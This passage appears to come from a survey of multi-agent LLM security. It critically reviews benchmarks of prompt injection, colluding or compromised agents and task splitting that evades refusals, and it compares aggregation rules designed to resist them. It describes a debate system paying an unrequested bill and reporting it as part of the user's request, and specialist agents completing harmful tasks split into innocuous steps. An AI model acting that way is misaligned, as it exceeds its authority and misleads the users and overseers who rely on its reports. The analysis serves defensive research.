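A debate becomes more dangerous when an agent can act on its outcome. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a debate, built on AutoGen. An orchestrator sends the same task to five debaters. Each proposes an answer, reads the other proposals and revises its own once. The orchestrator then reads the final reports and decides. The debaters can search documents and read files, but only the orchestrator can use write tools, which create files, send emails or make payments. In the main tests, all the agents ran on GPT-4o.

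The tasks included 100 factual questions from the SealQA collection, which the agents answered using document search. Another 56 tasks took place in a simulated workspace with email, calendars, travel bookings and bank accounts.

### The amplification factor

Liu and colleagues compare the debate with a single agent under the same attack. Their amplification factor is

AF = (effect of the attack on the debate) / (effect of the attack on one agent).

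Debate weakens the attack if the factor is below 1 and strengthens it if the factor is above 1. For wrong answers, the effect is the share of questions the system gets right without the attack and wrong with it. For unauthorised actions, it is the share of all tasks in which the system reads or writes something the task does not permit.

On the factual questions, the researchers put false documents in the databases of three of the five debaters. The debate lost 60.4% of its correct answers. This was 0.74 times the share that the single agent lost, which implies that the single agent lost about 82%.

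However, the single agent always had the false documents, while two of the debaters never did. If each exposed debater gave the wrong answer 82% of the time and the other two were always right, a plain majority vote would be wrong 55% of the time if the errors were independent and 82% of the time if they always coincided. The debate's 60% lies between these figures, so the two debaters' clean databases could explain the whole improvement.

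In at least one case, the orchestrator did better than a majority vote would have. The question was which American experimental physicist won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics. Three debaters with false documents answered John Clarke, and two others gave the correct answer, John Clauser. None of them changed their answer, but the orchestrator chose Clauser because it found no reliable sources for Clarke. It may also have learned the answer in training.

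In the workspace tasks, the attacker hid an instruction in a file or email that the agents had to read. The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one unauthorised action. The single-agent figures are calculated from the published factors.

| Aim of the hidden instruction | Single agent | Debate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 21 | 38 | 1.75 |
| Extra cost | 23 | 70 | 3.00 |
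| Unauthorised read | 50 | 96 | 1.93 |
| Unauthorised write | 64 | 79 | 1.22 |

Results were worse with debate in every row, but the discussion itself may not be the cause. If five agents each have an independent 50% chance of opening a forbidden file, at least one will open it 97% of the time, which is nearly the same as the debate's figure for unauthorised reads. The measure also combines reads with writes, so it does not show how many of the extra actions changed anything in the workspace.

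Some of the published factors are infinite because they divide by a single-agent rate of zero. When false documents promoted a wrong answer to the factual questions, for example, 36% of debates included an unauthorised action, but none of the single-agent runs did. The factor would also have been infinite if only 1% of debates had included one.

The attack may not have caused all of these actions either. Liu and colleagues found runs in which the orchestrator saved its answer or analysis to a new file, although the question asked only for an answer. The measure counts this as an unauthorised write and does not subtract the rate of such actions in runs without an attack.

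Other factors are limited by a high single-agent baseline. Under one attack, the single agent already exceeded its permissions on all 100 questions, so debate could not raise the factor above 1. Liu and colleagues dismiss two more factors as noise because each is based on at most two tasks.

### An address change that became a payment

In one workspace task, the user asked the system to read a file and update the address on a bank account. The attacker had added a note to the file, telling the agents to open a second file for missing context. The second file was an ordinary bill for 98.70 in rent, with payment details. The attacker had not altered the bill and did not ask anyone to pay it.

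The single agent read both files, updated the address and stopped. In the debate, two of the five agents first proposed both updating the address and paying the bill. One called the bill unrelated, one thought it might be relevant, and one wanted to update only the address. After reading each other's reports, all five recommended the payment. The orchestrator sent the money and described the payment as part of the user's request.

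A vote on the first proposals would have rejected the payment by three to two. Every agent had the user's instruction and could check it directly, so the other agents' opinions were poor evidence of what the user wanted. But the debaters treated another agent's recommendation as a reason to reinterpret the task. This single case shows that a debate among honest agents can turn a harmless-looking request to read a file into a payment, but not how often this happens.

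### Colluding debaters

Liu and colleagues also compromised one, two or three of the five debaters by replacing their instructions. The compromised debaters all argued for the same wrong answer in one version, and each chose its own in another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that became wrong and the number of questions each percentage appears to represent.

| Compromised debaters | Same wrong answer | Separate wrong answers |
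|---|---|---|
| One | 14.81 (8 of 54) | 7.55 (4 of 53) |
| Two | 16.98 (9 of 53) | 11.32 (6 of 53) |
| Three | 28.30 (15 of 53) | 11.32 (6 of 53) |

The denominators are small because the system answered only about 53 of the 100 questions correctly without an attack. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 18% to 42% for the measured rate of 28.30%, and from 8% to 27% for the measured rate of 14.81%. The first row also reports almost the same attack twice, since a single compromised agent has no other compromised agent to collude with. The two versions used different prompts, but their results differ by four questions, which suggests that other gaps of this size mean little.

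Liu and colleagues compared one attacked run with one clean run and counted every correct answer that became wrong as a success for the attack. Because the debaters' answers had some randomness, some might have changed without the attack. In tests where three compromised debaters pursued other goals, such as an unauthorised read, one or two answers still became wrong, which gives a rough guide to this variation. Chance probably explains little of the loss of 15 answers, but it could explain much of a loss of three or four.

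At most 3.26% of the honest debaters that started with the right answer (apparently 3 of 92) switched to a wrong one during the debate. The colluders therefore succeeded mostly by influencing the orchestrator.

For example, one question asked which film ranked first in worldwide box-office earnings. Both honest debaters first answered, correctly, *Avatar*. After three colluders argued for *Avengers: Endgame*, the honest debaters became unsure, though neither endorsed the colluders' answer. The orchestrator chose *Endgame* because a majority supported it. If the switching rate doesn't count debaters that only become unsure, it understates the colluders' influence.

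Longer debates did not help. The loss was 28.30% after one round of revision, 26.92% after two and 33.33% after three.

The orchestrator was much less careful about actions than about answers. When the three compromised debaters asked for an unauthorised write, 96% of runs included an unauthorised action, compared with 49% when they promoted a wrong answer. Since only the orchestrator can write, it probably carried out most of these requests. The figure for unauthorised reads was 100%, but this is less informative because a compromised debater can open a forbidden file without persuading anyone.

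Newer models did much better. With three colluders, the loss of correct answers fell from 15 of 53 questions for GPT-4o to about 4 of 58 (6.90%) for GPT-5 and about 2 of 61 (3.28%) for GPT-6 Astra. The last two counts are too small to show that Astra is safer than GPT-5. Unauthorised actions also fell, to 12% of runs for GPT-5 and 7% for Astra. Each model also played the colluders, so greater resistance may not explain all of the improvement.

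A compromised orchestrator succeeded every time, whether the goal was a wrong answer or an unauthorised action. This was almost inevitable, because its instructions were to ignore the debaters and return a chosen wrong answer, or to use a forbidden tool. The hub failures described earlier were less complete, in some cases because the compromised agent had no hostile goal, as in the hierarchy that Chen and colleagues tested.

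### Why earlier debates lost more

In the persuasion experiments, a single adversary often did more damage than three colluders did in *MADBench*, largely because the groups reached decisions differently. In a majority vote, three colluders out of five always win if they all stick to the same answer. The orchestrator in *MADBench* could reject their answer if the evidence looked weak, and usually did.

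The studies also used different models, and the largest earlier losses came from GPT-3.5 and small open models. Honest GPT-4o debaters were barely swayed in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues either, so the two studies' results are consistent for the model they share.

The questions probably helped too, since debaters with clean databases could search for evidence instead of relying on memory. The colluders also made less effort to persuade, following fixed instructions, whereas Ju and colleagues trained their insider to find arguments that worked. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better arguments might convince more honest agents. Their results are therefore weak evidence that a debate would withstand a trained persuader, particularly if it ends in a vote.

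*MESA* (2026) offers another reason why debates can resist a false message. It measured the effect of corrupting one communication channel at a time. In a customer-service team, the attacks' average success rate ranged from about 10% in a mesh to 35% in a chain, but it was at most 7% in debates. Each customer-service agent held different facts that the supervisor needed, so one false report could mislead the supervisor. The debaters all had the same question and could work out the answer for themselves.

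### Teams of specialists with dangerous tools

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *TAMAS*, tested teams in which four agents had different jobs and tools. A legal team, for example, had agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The other teams worked in news, education, finance and healthcare. The benchmark has 300 attacks, 50 of each of six kinds, and 211 simulated tools, some of them malicious. It covers ten models and three ways of organising a team:

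- With a central orchestrator, one agent plans the work and assigns each step. AutoGen's version is called Magentic-One, and CrewAI has its own.
- In a sequential team, agents take turns in a fixed order. AutoGen calls this Round Robin, and CrewAI has an equivalent.
- In AutoGen's Swarm, each agent chooses the next one.

The table shows average attack success rates, in per cent, for the seven models that ran in all five set-ups.

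| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm | CrewAI, central | CrewAI, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction added to the user's request | 81 | 89 | 82 | 60 | 52 |
| False claim of authority | 81 | 91 | 89 | 67 | 61 |
| Instruction hidden in a tool's output | 31 | 69 | 59 | 35 | 43 |
| One compromised agent | 43 | 50 | 51 | 49 | 58 |
| Two colluding agents | 5 | 13 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
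| Two agents that contradict each other | 11 | 24 | 13 | 21 | 33 |

The sequential CrewAI team resisted attacks in the user's message best, but it did worst with one compromised agent. Team organisation mattered most when the attacker hid an instruction in a tool's output. Magentic-One probably did better than Round Robin here because its orchestrator assigned steps from a plan based on the user's request, while in Round Robin every agent got a turn whether the plan needed it or not. This advantage depends on the orchestrator not being compromised.

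The rates for one compromised agent are less reliable. The agent returned false, arbitrary or missing results, and the attack counted as successful if the team gave misleading output or failed at its task. But the teams often failed for ordinary reasons too. On harmless tasks, the same seven models used on average only 35% to 75% of the tools they needed, depending on the set-up. The researchers did not subtract these ordinary failures from the attack's success rates. They also used GPT-4o as a judge, and its labels for this attack matched human labels only moderately well, with an F1 score of 80%. The rates for the three AutoGen teams, which range from 43% to 51%, are therefore too close to rank the teams.

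The collusion rates are low partly because an attack counted as successful only if both agents used their malicious tools. At least one of the two did so in 18% to 48% of Round Robin cases, depending on the model.

Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a compromised agent that used only persuasion, and it never succeeded with any model or team. They suggest that current agents are fairly resistant to persuasion alone, but the trained persuaders discussed earlier show that this conclusion is too general. The attack may have failed because its arguments were weak, or because making an agent take a harmful action is different from changing its answer.

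They also conclude that CrewAI is safer than AutoGen, based on a score that rewards refusals. On the seven shared models, CrewAI's central set-up averaged 37.1 and AutoGen's, Magentic-One, averaged 31.1. But Llama 3.1 8B refused unusually often in CrewAI, and excluding it changes the averages to 30.5 and 30.9. CrewAI still leads in the sequential set-ups, with 26.7 compared with 21.3 for AutoGen's Round Robin. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* had found more refusals in AutoGen, so neither framework is consistently safer.

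### Roles, topology and memory

*TAMAS* compares complete set-ups that differ in several ways at once. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) changes one feature at a time, across 13 designs. The attacker is a malicious user, and all the agents are honest. The harmful requests require the agents to control a web browser, write code or operate a desktop computer. The table shows the percentage of these requests that GPT-4o agents completed.

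| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator with one worker | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator with two specialists | 38.0 | 25.6 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator with four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Four specialists in a mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

Dividing a harmful browser task between two specialists nearly quadrupled the completion rate, while delegating it to one worker halved it. Hagag and colleagues explain that a specialist sees only a small instruction, such as filling in a form, and cannot tell that the whole task is harmful. In the mesh, where every agent could see the goal, the completion rate was lower than for a single agent.

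On coding tasks, the chain was the most dangerous design. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program in the usual order, so a harmful request probably looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The desktop results are less certain because there were only 44 harmful requests, and the star and the chain differed by three.

Tests of ordinary performance would not have revealed these risks. The browser teams with an orchestrator and specialists completed 95% to 98% of harmless tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent.

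Letting agents see more of each other's work had no consistent effect. When all agents shared a full record of actions and reasoning, harmful completions on coding tasks rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the star but fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the mesh. Hagag and colleagues report a steady increase in the desktop mesh as agents received more information, from 13.6% to 15.9% to 18.2%, but each step represents one more completed request.

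The model often mattered more than the design. On browser tasks, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful requests with any design. Using two specialists instead of a single agent raised the rate from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5.4 was less secure on desktop tasks, where it completed 11.4% of harmful requests alone and 15.9% with an orchestrator and one worker.

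Although none of these agents was compromised, the results suggest what a hostile orchestrator could achieve with honest specialists. In the GPT-4o browser team with four specialists, the honest orchestrator refused 45 of the 100 harmful requests while planning. The team refused only two of the remaining 55 during execution. On coding tasks, it refused 51 of 119. A hostile orchestrator would not refuse at the planning stage, and the browser specialists would probably refuse very few of its requests. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the requests an honest orchestrator lets through are likely to be less obviously harmful than those it refuses.

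### Six systems in one benchmark

No known report from a deployed system compares how these frameworks behave when an agent is compromised, so the evidence comes from laboratory evaluations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, found 44 whose main contribution was such an evaluation. Only 32 of the 44 gave information about the models they used.

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one malicious agent into MetaGPT, AutoGen, CAMEL, AgentVerse, self-consistency and the debate method of Du and colleagues. The benchmark has 1,356 test cases in maths, code, science and medicine, with attacks meant to redirect the system, spoil its work or extract private information. An and colleagues chose complex problems that were easy to divide, because one honest agent can often solve a simple problem alone, which hides the damage. The results may therefore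 overstate the harm a malicious agent would do on simpler problems.

They also tested whether topology alone could predict an attack's outcome by keeping each network's connections the same and changing only the descriptions of the agents' roles. An attack that nearly always succeeded with one set of roles could almost always fail with another. The effect of topology also changed with the roles, so a result for a star or a chain may not apply to another system with the same shape.

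To measure how well an attack spreads, An and colleagues weight the success rate for each compromised agent by that agent's distance from the final answer. Suppose that attacks on three agents in a chain succeed 20%, 40% and 100% of the time, and that the agents are three, two and one steps from the answer. The weighted score is

(3 × 20% + 2 × 40% + 1 × 100%) / 6 = 40%,

compared with a simple average of 53%. The score gives the least weight to the agent closest to the answer, because an attack there does not have to spread. A system can therefore score well even if whoever controls its last agent always succeeds.

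## Aggregation rules designed to tolerate malicious agents

Several research groups have designed aggregation rules that limit how far any one agent can change the result. To compare them, suppose five agents answer the leap-year question. Three honest agents answer 25, a fourth honest agent forgets the exception for 1900 and answers 26, and a compromised fifth agent always argues for 26. A plain vote returns 25 by three to two, but the compromised agent needs to persuade only one more agent for 26 to win.

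### Discarding extreme numbers

The oldest of these rules come from control engineering, where sensors or robots have to agree on a common number. In W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), each agent discards the F highest and F lowest numbers it receives and moves to an average of the rest. F is the largest number of compromised agents the agent expects to hear from.

If the compromised agent answers 90, the plain average of the five answers is 38.2. With F = 1, the rule drops the 90 and one of the 25s, leaving 25, 25 and 26, which average 25.3. The result is the same if the compromised agent answers 26, so a wildly wrong answer moves the average no further than a slightly wrong one.

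Filtering also removes honest messages, so the network needs spare connections. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. W-MSR is guaranteed to work in a (2F + 1)-robust network if no honest agent hears from more than F compromised ones. Five agents that all hear each other form a 3-robust network, which is just enough for F = 1. A ring of five is only 1-robust. If every agent in the ring drops one message, two pairs of neighbours can each lose contact with the rest. Even a highly connected network can fail. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) gives an example of one that the filter splits into two halves that never agree.

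The guarantee is that honest agents will converge on a number within the range of their own starting values. In the example they converge on 25⅓, which cannot be a number of leap years. If three of the four honest agents had forgotten the exception, the group could settle on 26 and the guarantee would still hold.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested this kind of filter on a group of 15 honest agents that ran on a small Llama model and had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In theory, such a group can tolerate seven hostile agents. Without the filter, it agreed in one of ten runs with two hostile agents and in three of ten with four. With the filter, it agreed in every run in both cases. The filter also worked when it was set to handle six hostile agents and there were fewer or none, which is useful because a defender rarely knows the number. It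 adds almost no computation, since sorting numbers needs no extra model calls.

But the hostile agents did not know about the filter and were told to name numbers near the ends of the range, which are the ones it removes. They also sent only numbers, so they could not argue. When Ju and colleagues used W-MSR in their own number game, it raised agreement from 30.4% to 66.1% against an agent that named random positions, but only from 14.0% to 23.3% against their trained insider.

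Because text has no highest or lowest value to discard, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, converted each agent's reasoning into a point in space, with similar meanings close together, and rejected outliers. At a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of honest replies, this filter caught at most 8% of attacks that corrupted an agent's reasoning but not its verdict. It missed the rest because honest explanations differed from each other more than the attacks differed from them. A filter that compared wording caught 38–80%.

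Xu and colleagues also found that their protocol could certify the wrong side of a vote. When eight honest agents split five to three, two compromised agents could join the three and force a tie, which the published tie-break rule resolved in the compromised agents' favour. The result carried a valid certificate of agreement. Requiring a margin of at least one vote fixed this.

### Weighting answers by stated confidence

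Confidence scores can rank answers that have no numerical order. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes CP-WBFT, in which each agent states its confidence from 0 to 1. An agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The answer with the highest average confidence then wins, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

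Suppose the three agents that answered 25 state a confidence of 0.9 and the mistaken honest agent states 0.6. If the compromised agent states 0.5, all five should end up with 25, but if it states 1.0, all four honest agents adopt 26 in the first step. One false confidence value is therefore enough to make the honest agents abandon an answer that would have won a plain vote.

A second version of CP-WBFT uses a trained classifier, or probe, to estimate each agent's confidence from its model's internal activations. An agent can't raise its score just by claiming a confidence of 1.0, but the defender needs access to the internals of every agent's model, which is impossible if an outsider runs one of them.

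Zheng and colleagues report that CP-WBFT works when six of seven agents are "Byzantine". These six were weaker models answering normally, not hostile agents. In one group, for example, they were GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside one GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. In fully connected groups, the probe raised average accuracy from 14.3%, or one agent in seven, to 100% on both maths and safety questions. Stated confidence raised it from 70.0% to 90.0% on maths, but only from 25.7% to 30.0% on safety. The method can evidently pick out one good model among weak ones, but the experiment did not include an agent that lied about its confidence.

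### Confidence judged by the receiver

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) proposed Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), a rule that ignores what agents claim about themselves. Each agent uses its own model to score its own answer and every answer it receives. It then discards up to F of the answers that scored lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and revises its answer after reading the rest.

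In the example, an agent that answered 25 might score its own answer at 0.9, the mistaken honest agent's 26 at 0.4 and the compromised agent's 26 at 0.3. With F = 1, it discards only the compromised agent's answer. The mistaken agent might prefer its own answer and discard one of the 25s, but two would remain that could correct it.

Lee and colleagues compared the two rules in groups of seven agents. The first three tests had four strong honest agents, two weaker honest agents and one adversary that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. The fourth had four strong agents and three such adversaries. The table shows results, in per cent, for fully connected groups.

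| Questions and strong model | Strong agents' accuracy before any exchange | Honest majority right: CP-WBFT | Honest majority right: SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competitions), GPT-4o-mini | 81 | 49.0 | 78.0 |
| Common sense, GPT-5 | 83–85 | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition maths), Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78 | 0 | 76.7 |
| HMMT-25 (harder competition maths), GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 10.0 | 93.3 |

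Using a better model did not protect CP-WBFT: an adversary that merely claimed to be certain cut the accuracy of the GPT-5 agents from 85% to 17%. SAC's result is less impressive than it looks, because SAC mostly preserved what the strong agents already knew. In the last test, all four strong agents began with the right answer to every question, so a plain vote on the seven agents' first answers would have scored 100%.

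The adversary was also much weaker against SAC than against CP-WBFT. It replayed answers from a weak model and attached a false confidence, but SAC doesn't use confidence, so the adversary was equivalent to an ordinary weak agent. A persuasive adversary can attack the scores, because an honest agent that finds a false argument convincing will give it a high score and keep it. SAC recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the trained insider that Ju and colleagues built, less than W-MSR did.

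Lee and colleagues prove that in an (F + 1)-robust network, filtering leaves every agent with something to read and does not split the group into isolated parts. They also prove that the answers an agent keeps score no lower than the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. These guarantees cover connections and scores, and a score is only one model's rating of an answer. The rule also needs n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. With the seven agents and six rounds in these tests, that is 91 calls, compared with seven for a vote.

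### Reputation and the agent that waits

All the rules so far judge an agent only on the current question. A system that uses the same agents repeatedly can also weight each one by its past performance. But an adversary can exploit this by answering honestly until others trust it. If the compromised agent in the example has earned a weight of 3 while the others have 1 each, 26 gets four points and 25 gets three.

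*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines each agent's reputation with a check on each new answer. The check measures how far the answer agrees with the others and how highly a small verifier model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rates it. A separate model screens for signs of manipulation. A suspicious answer loses weight even if the agent that gave it has a good reputation. If the check cuts the compromised agent's weight from 3 to 0.5, the answer 25 wins by 3 points to 1.5. MiniRep also caps the total influence of agents that run on the same model, and updates every agent's reputation after each question.

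Zhang and colleagues compared MiniRep with seven other rules, including plain voting and older reputation systems, on 100 tasks in each of three areas. The tests used ten agents drawn from seven commercially available models, with three of the agents malicious. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over different mixes of models and, for the attacked runs, over seven attacks.

| Tasks | MiniRep, no attack | Best other rule, no attack | MiniRep, attacked | Best other rule, attacked |
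|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 66.75 | 59.25 | 61.95 | 54.37 |
| Programming | 77.75 | 79.50 | 78.15 | 77.92 |
| Labelling emotions | 21.75 | 21.50 | 21.16 | 19.59 |

MiniRep led on maths by about 7.5 points both with and without an attack, so most of that lead probably comes from choosing better among honest answers. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that MiniRep resists attacks.

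Zhang and colleagues report eight programming tests in which the malicious agents behaved well before attacking. MiniRep beat the best other rule in five tests by one to three tasks out of 100, tied with it in two, and lost to it in one by three tasks. The best other rule in each test still scored 78–82%, which is not very surprising given that seven of the ten agents were honest.

The main tests also had no debate rounds, so the malicious agents could submit wrong answers but could not persuade other agents. Using MiniRep also requires knowing which agents share a model. An operator can know this for its own agents, but an outsider could lie about it.

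### Scoring the whole debate

*FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of honest agents giving up a correct initial answer. It scores every answer that appears during the debate instead of counting only the last ones. An answer gets 20 points for each agent that starts with it. After each round of debate, it gains 20 for each agent that keeps it and 30 for each that switches to it, and loses 25 for each that abandons it. The rule halves these gains and losses in the first round of debate and shrinks them further in later rounds, because agents are more likely to be conforming by then.

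Suppose all four honest agents start with 25, and the compromised agent persuades two of them to switch to 26. A vote on the last answers would return 26 by three to two. Free-MAD would still return 25, because it also counts the early answers: 25 has 80 − 25 + 20 = 75 points and 26 has 20 + 30 + 10 = 60. In the original example, where one honest agent starts with 26, persuading a single agent is enough to make 26 win by 75 points to 67.5. The rule counts a change of mind as a sign that an agent has found a better answer, which is reasonable among honest agents but helps a persuasive compromised agent.

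Cui and colleagues tested groups of three or four agents that mixed a small Qwen model with either a larger Qwen model or DeepSeek-V3. Over eight benchmarks, Free-MAD averaged 64.4% accuracy after one round of debate, compared with 54.1% for the method of Du and colleagues. The agents in Free-MAD also had instructions to look for flaws in each other's reasoning and not to follow the majority. When agents had those instructions but chose the answer by an ordinary vote, accuracy was 55.7%, so most of the improvement came from the scoring. Free-MAD also takes little compute, because one round was about as accurate as two rounds of ordinary debate and the scoring needs no model.

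The robustness test of Free-MAD cut some agents off from the others' messages. This lowered the accuracy of ordinary debate by up to 20% and left Free-MAD's almost unchanged. Cui and colleagues suggest that the isolated agents were also spared the others' mistakes. The result is evidence that Free-MAD tolerates lost messages, but the test did not include a lying agent that tries to persuade the others.

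### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Another weakness of teams that divide up the work is that they can end up with no agent taking responsibility for the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in teams of non-adversarial agents that all ran on Claude models and worked towards a shared goal.

In the main experiment, a project manager and eight coders built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. Teams gave up more safety than a single agent running on the same model. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 35 to 36 points lower for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only about 1 to 5 points lower for two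 less capable models.

Peer review among agents did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught to an average of 26 percentage points above the ordinary team's. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead alone was less consistent, and the lead and specification together worked best.

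Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a problem they had found outside their own assignment. On the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. An honest agent might overlook sabotage for the same reason, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test that. A safety lead that can change any file would also be a valuable target, like the Inspector that Huang and colleagues added to their systems.

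### Adding these rules to role-based frameworks

Some defences don't need two agents doing the same job, so a developer could add them to MetaGPT, AutoGen, AgentVerse or CAMEL. They include a safety lead, the Challenger and Inspector, a record of confirmed claims, sceptical instructions and adversarially trained agents. Rules that filter, weight or score answers are harder to add because they need several agents answering the same question.

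In AgentVerse's horizontal form, several experts already make proposals, so a developer could replace the function that merges them with one of these rules. The vertical form has only one solver and would need more. In AutoGen, the developer can have several agents answer before a program applies the rule. CAMEL has only one assistant, so if the user agent discards that assistant's message, it has nothing left to read. A developer would have to run several separate user-assistant pairs and compare the programs they write, for example by running each program on the same dates. W-MSR could then filter the numbers that the programs return, but not the code.

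To outvote one compromised engineer, MetaGPT would need several engineers working from the same design. They would all still follow any error in the requirements, so to guard against that, the developer would have to duplicate the product manager and the architect too, and run several complete pipelines.
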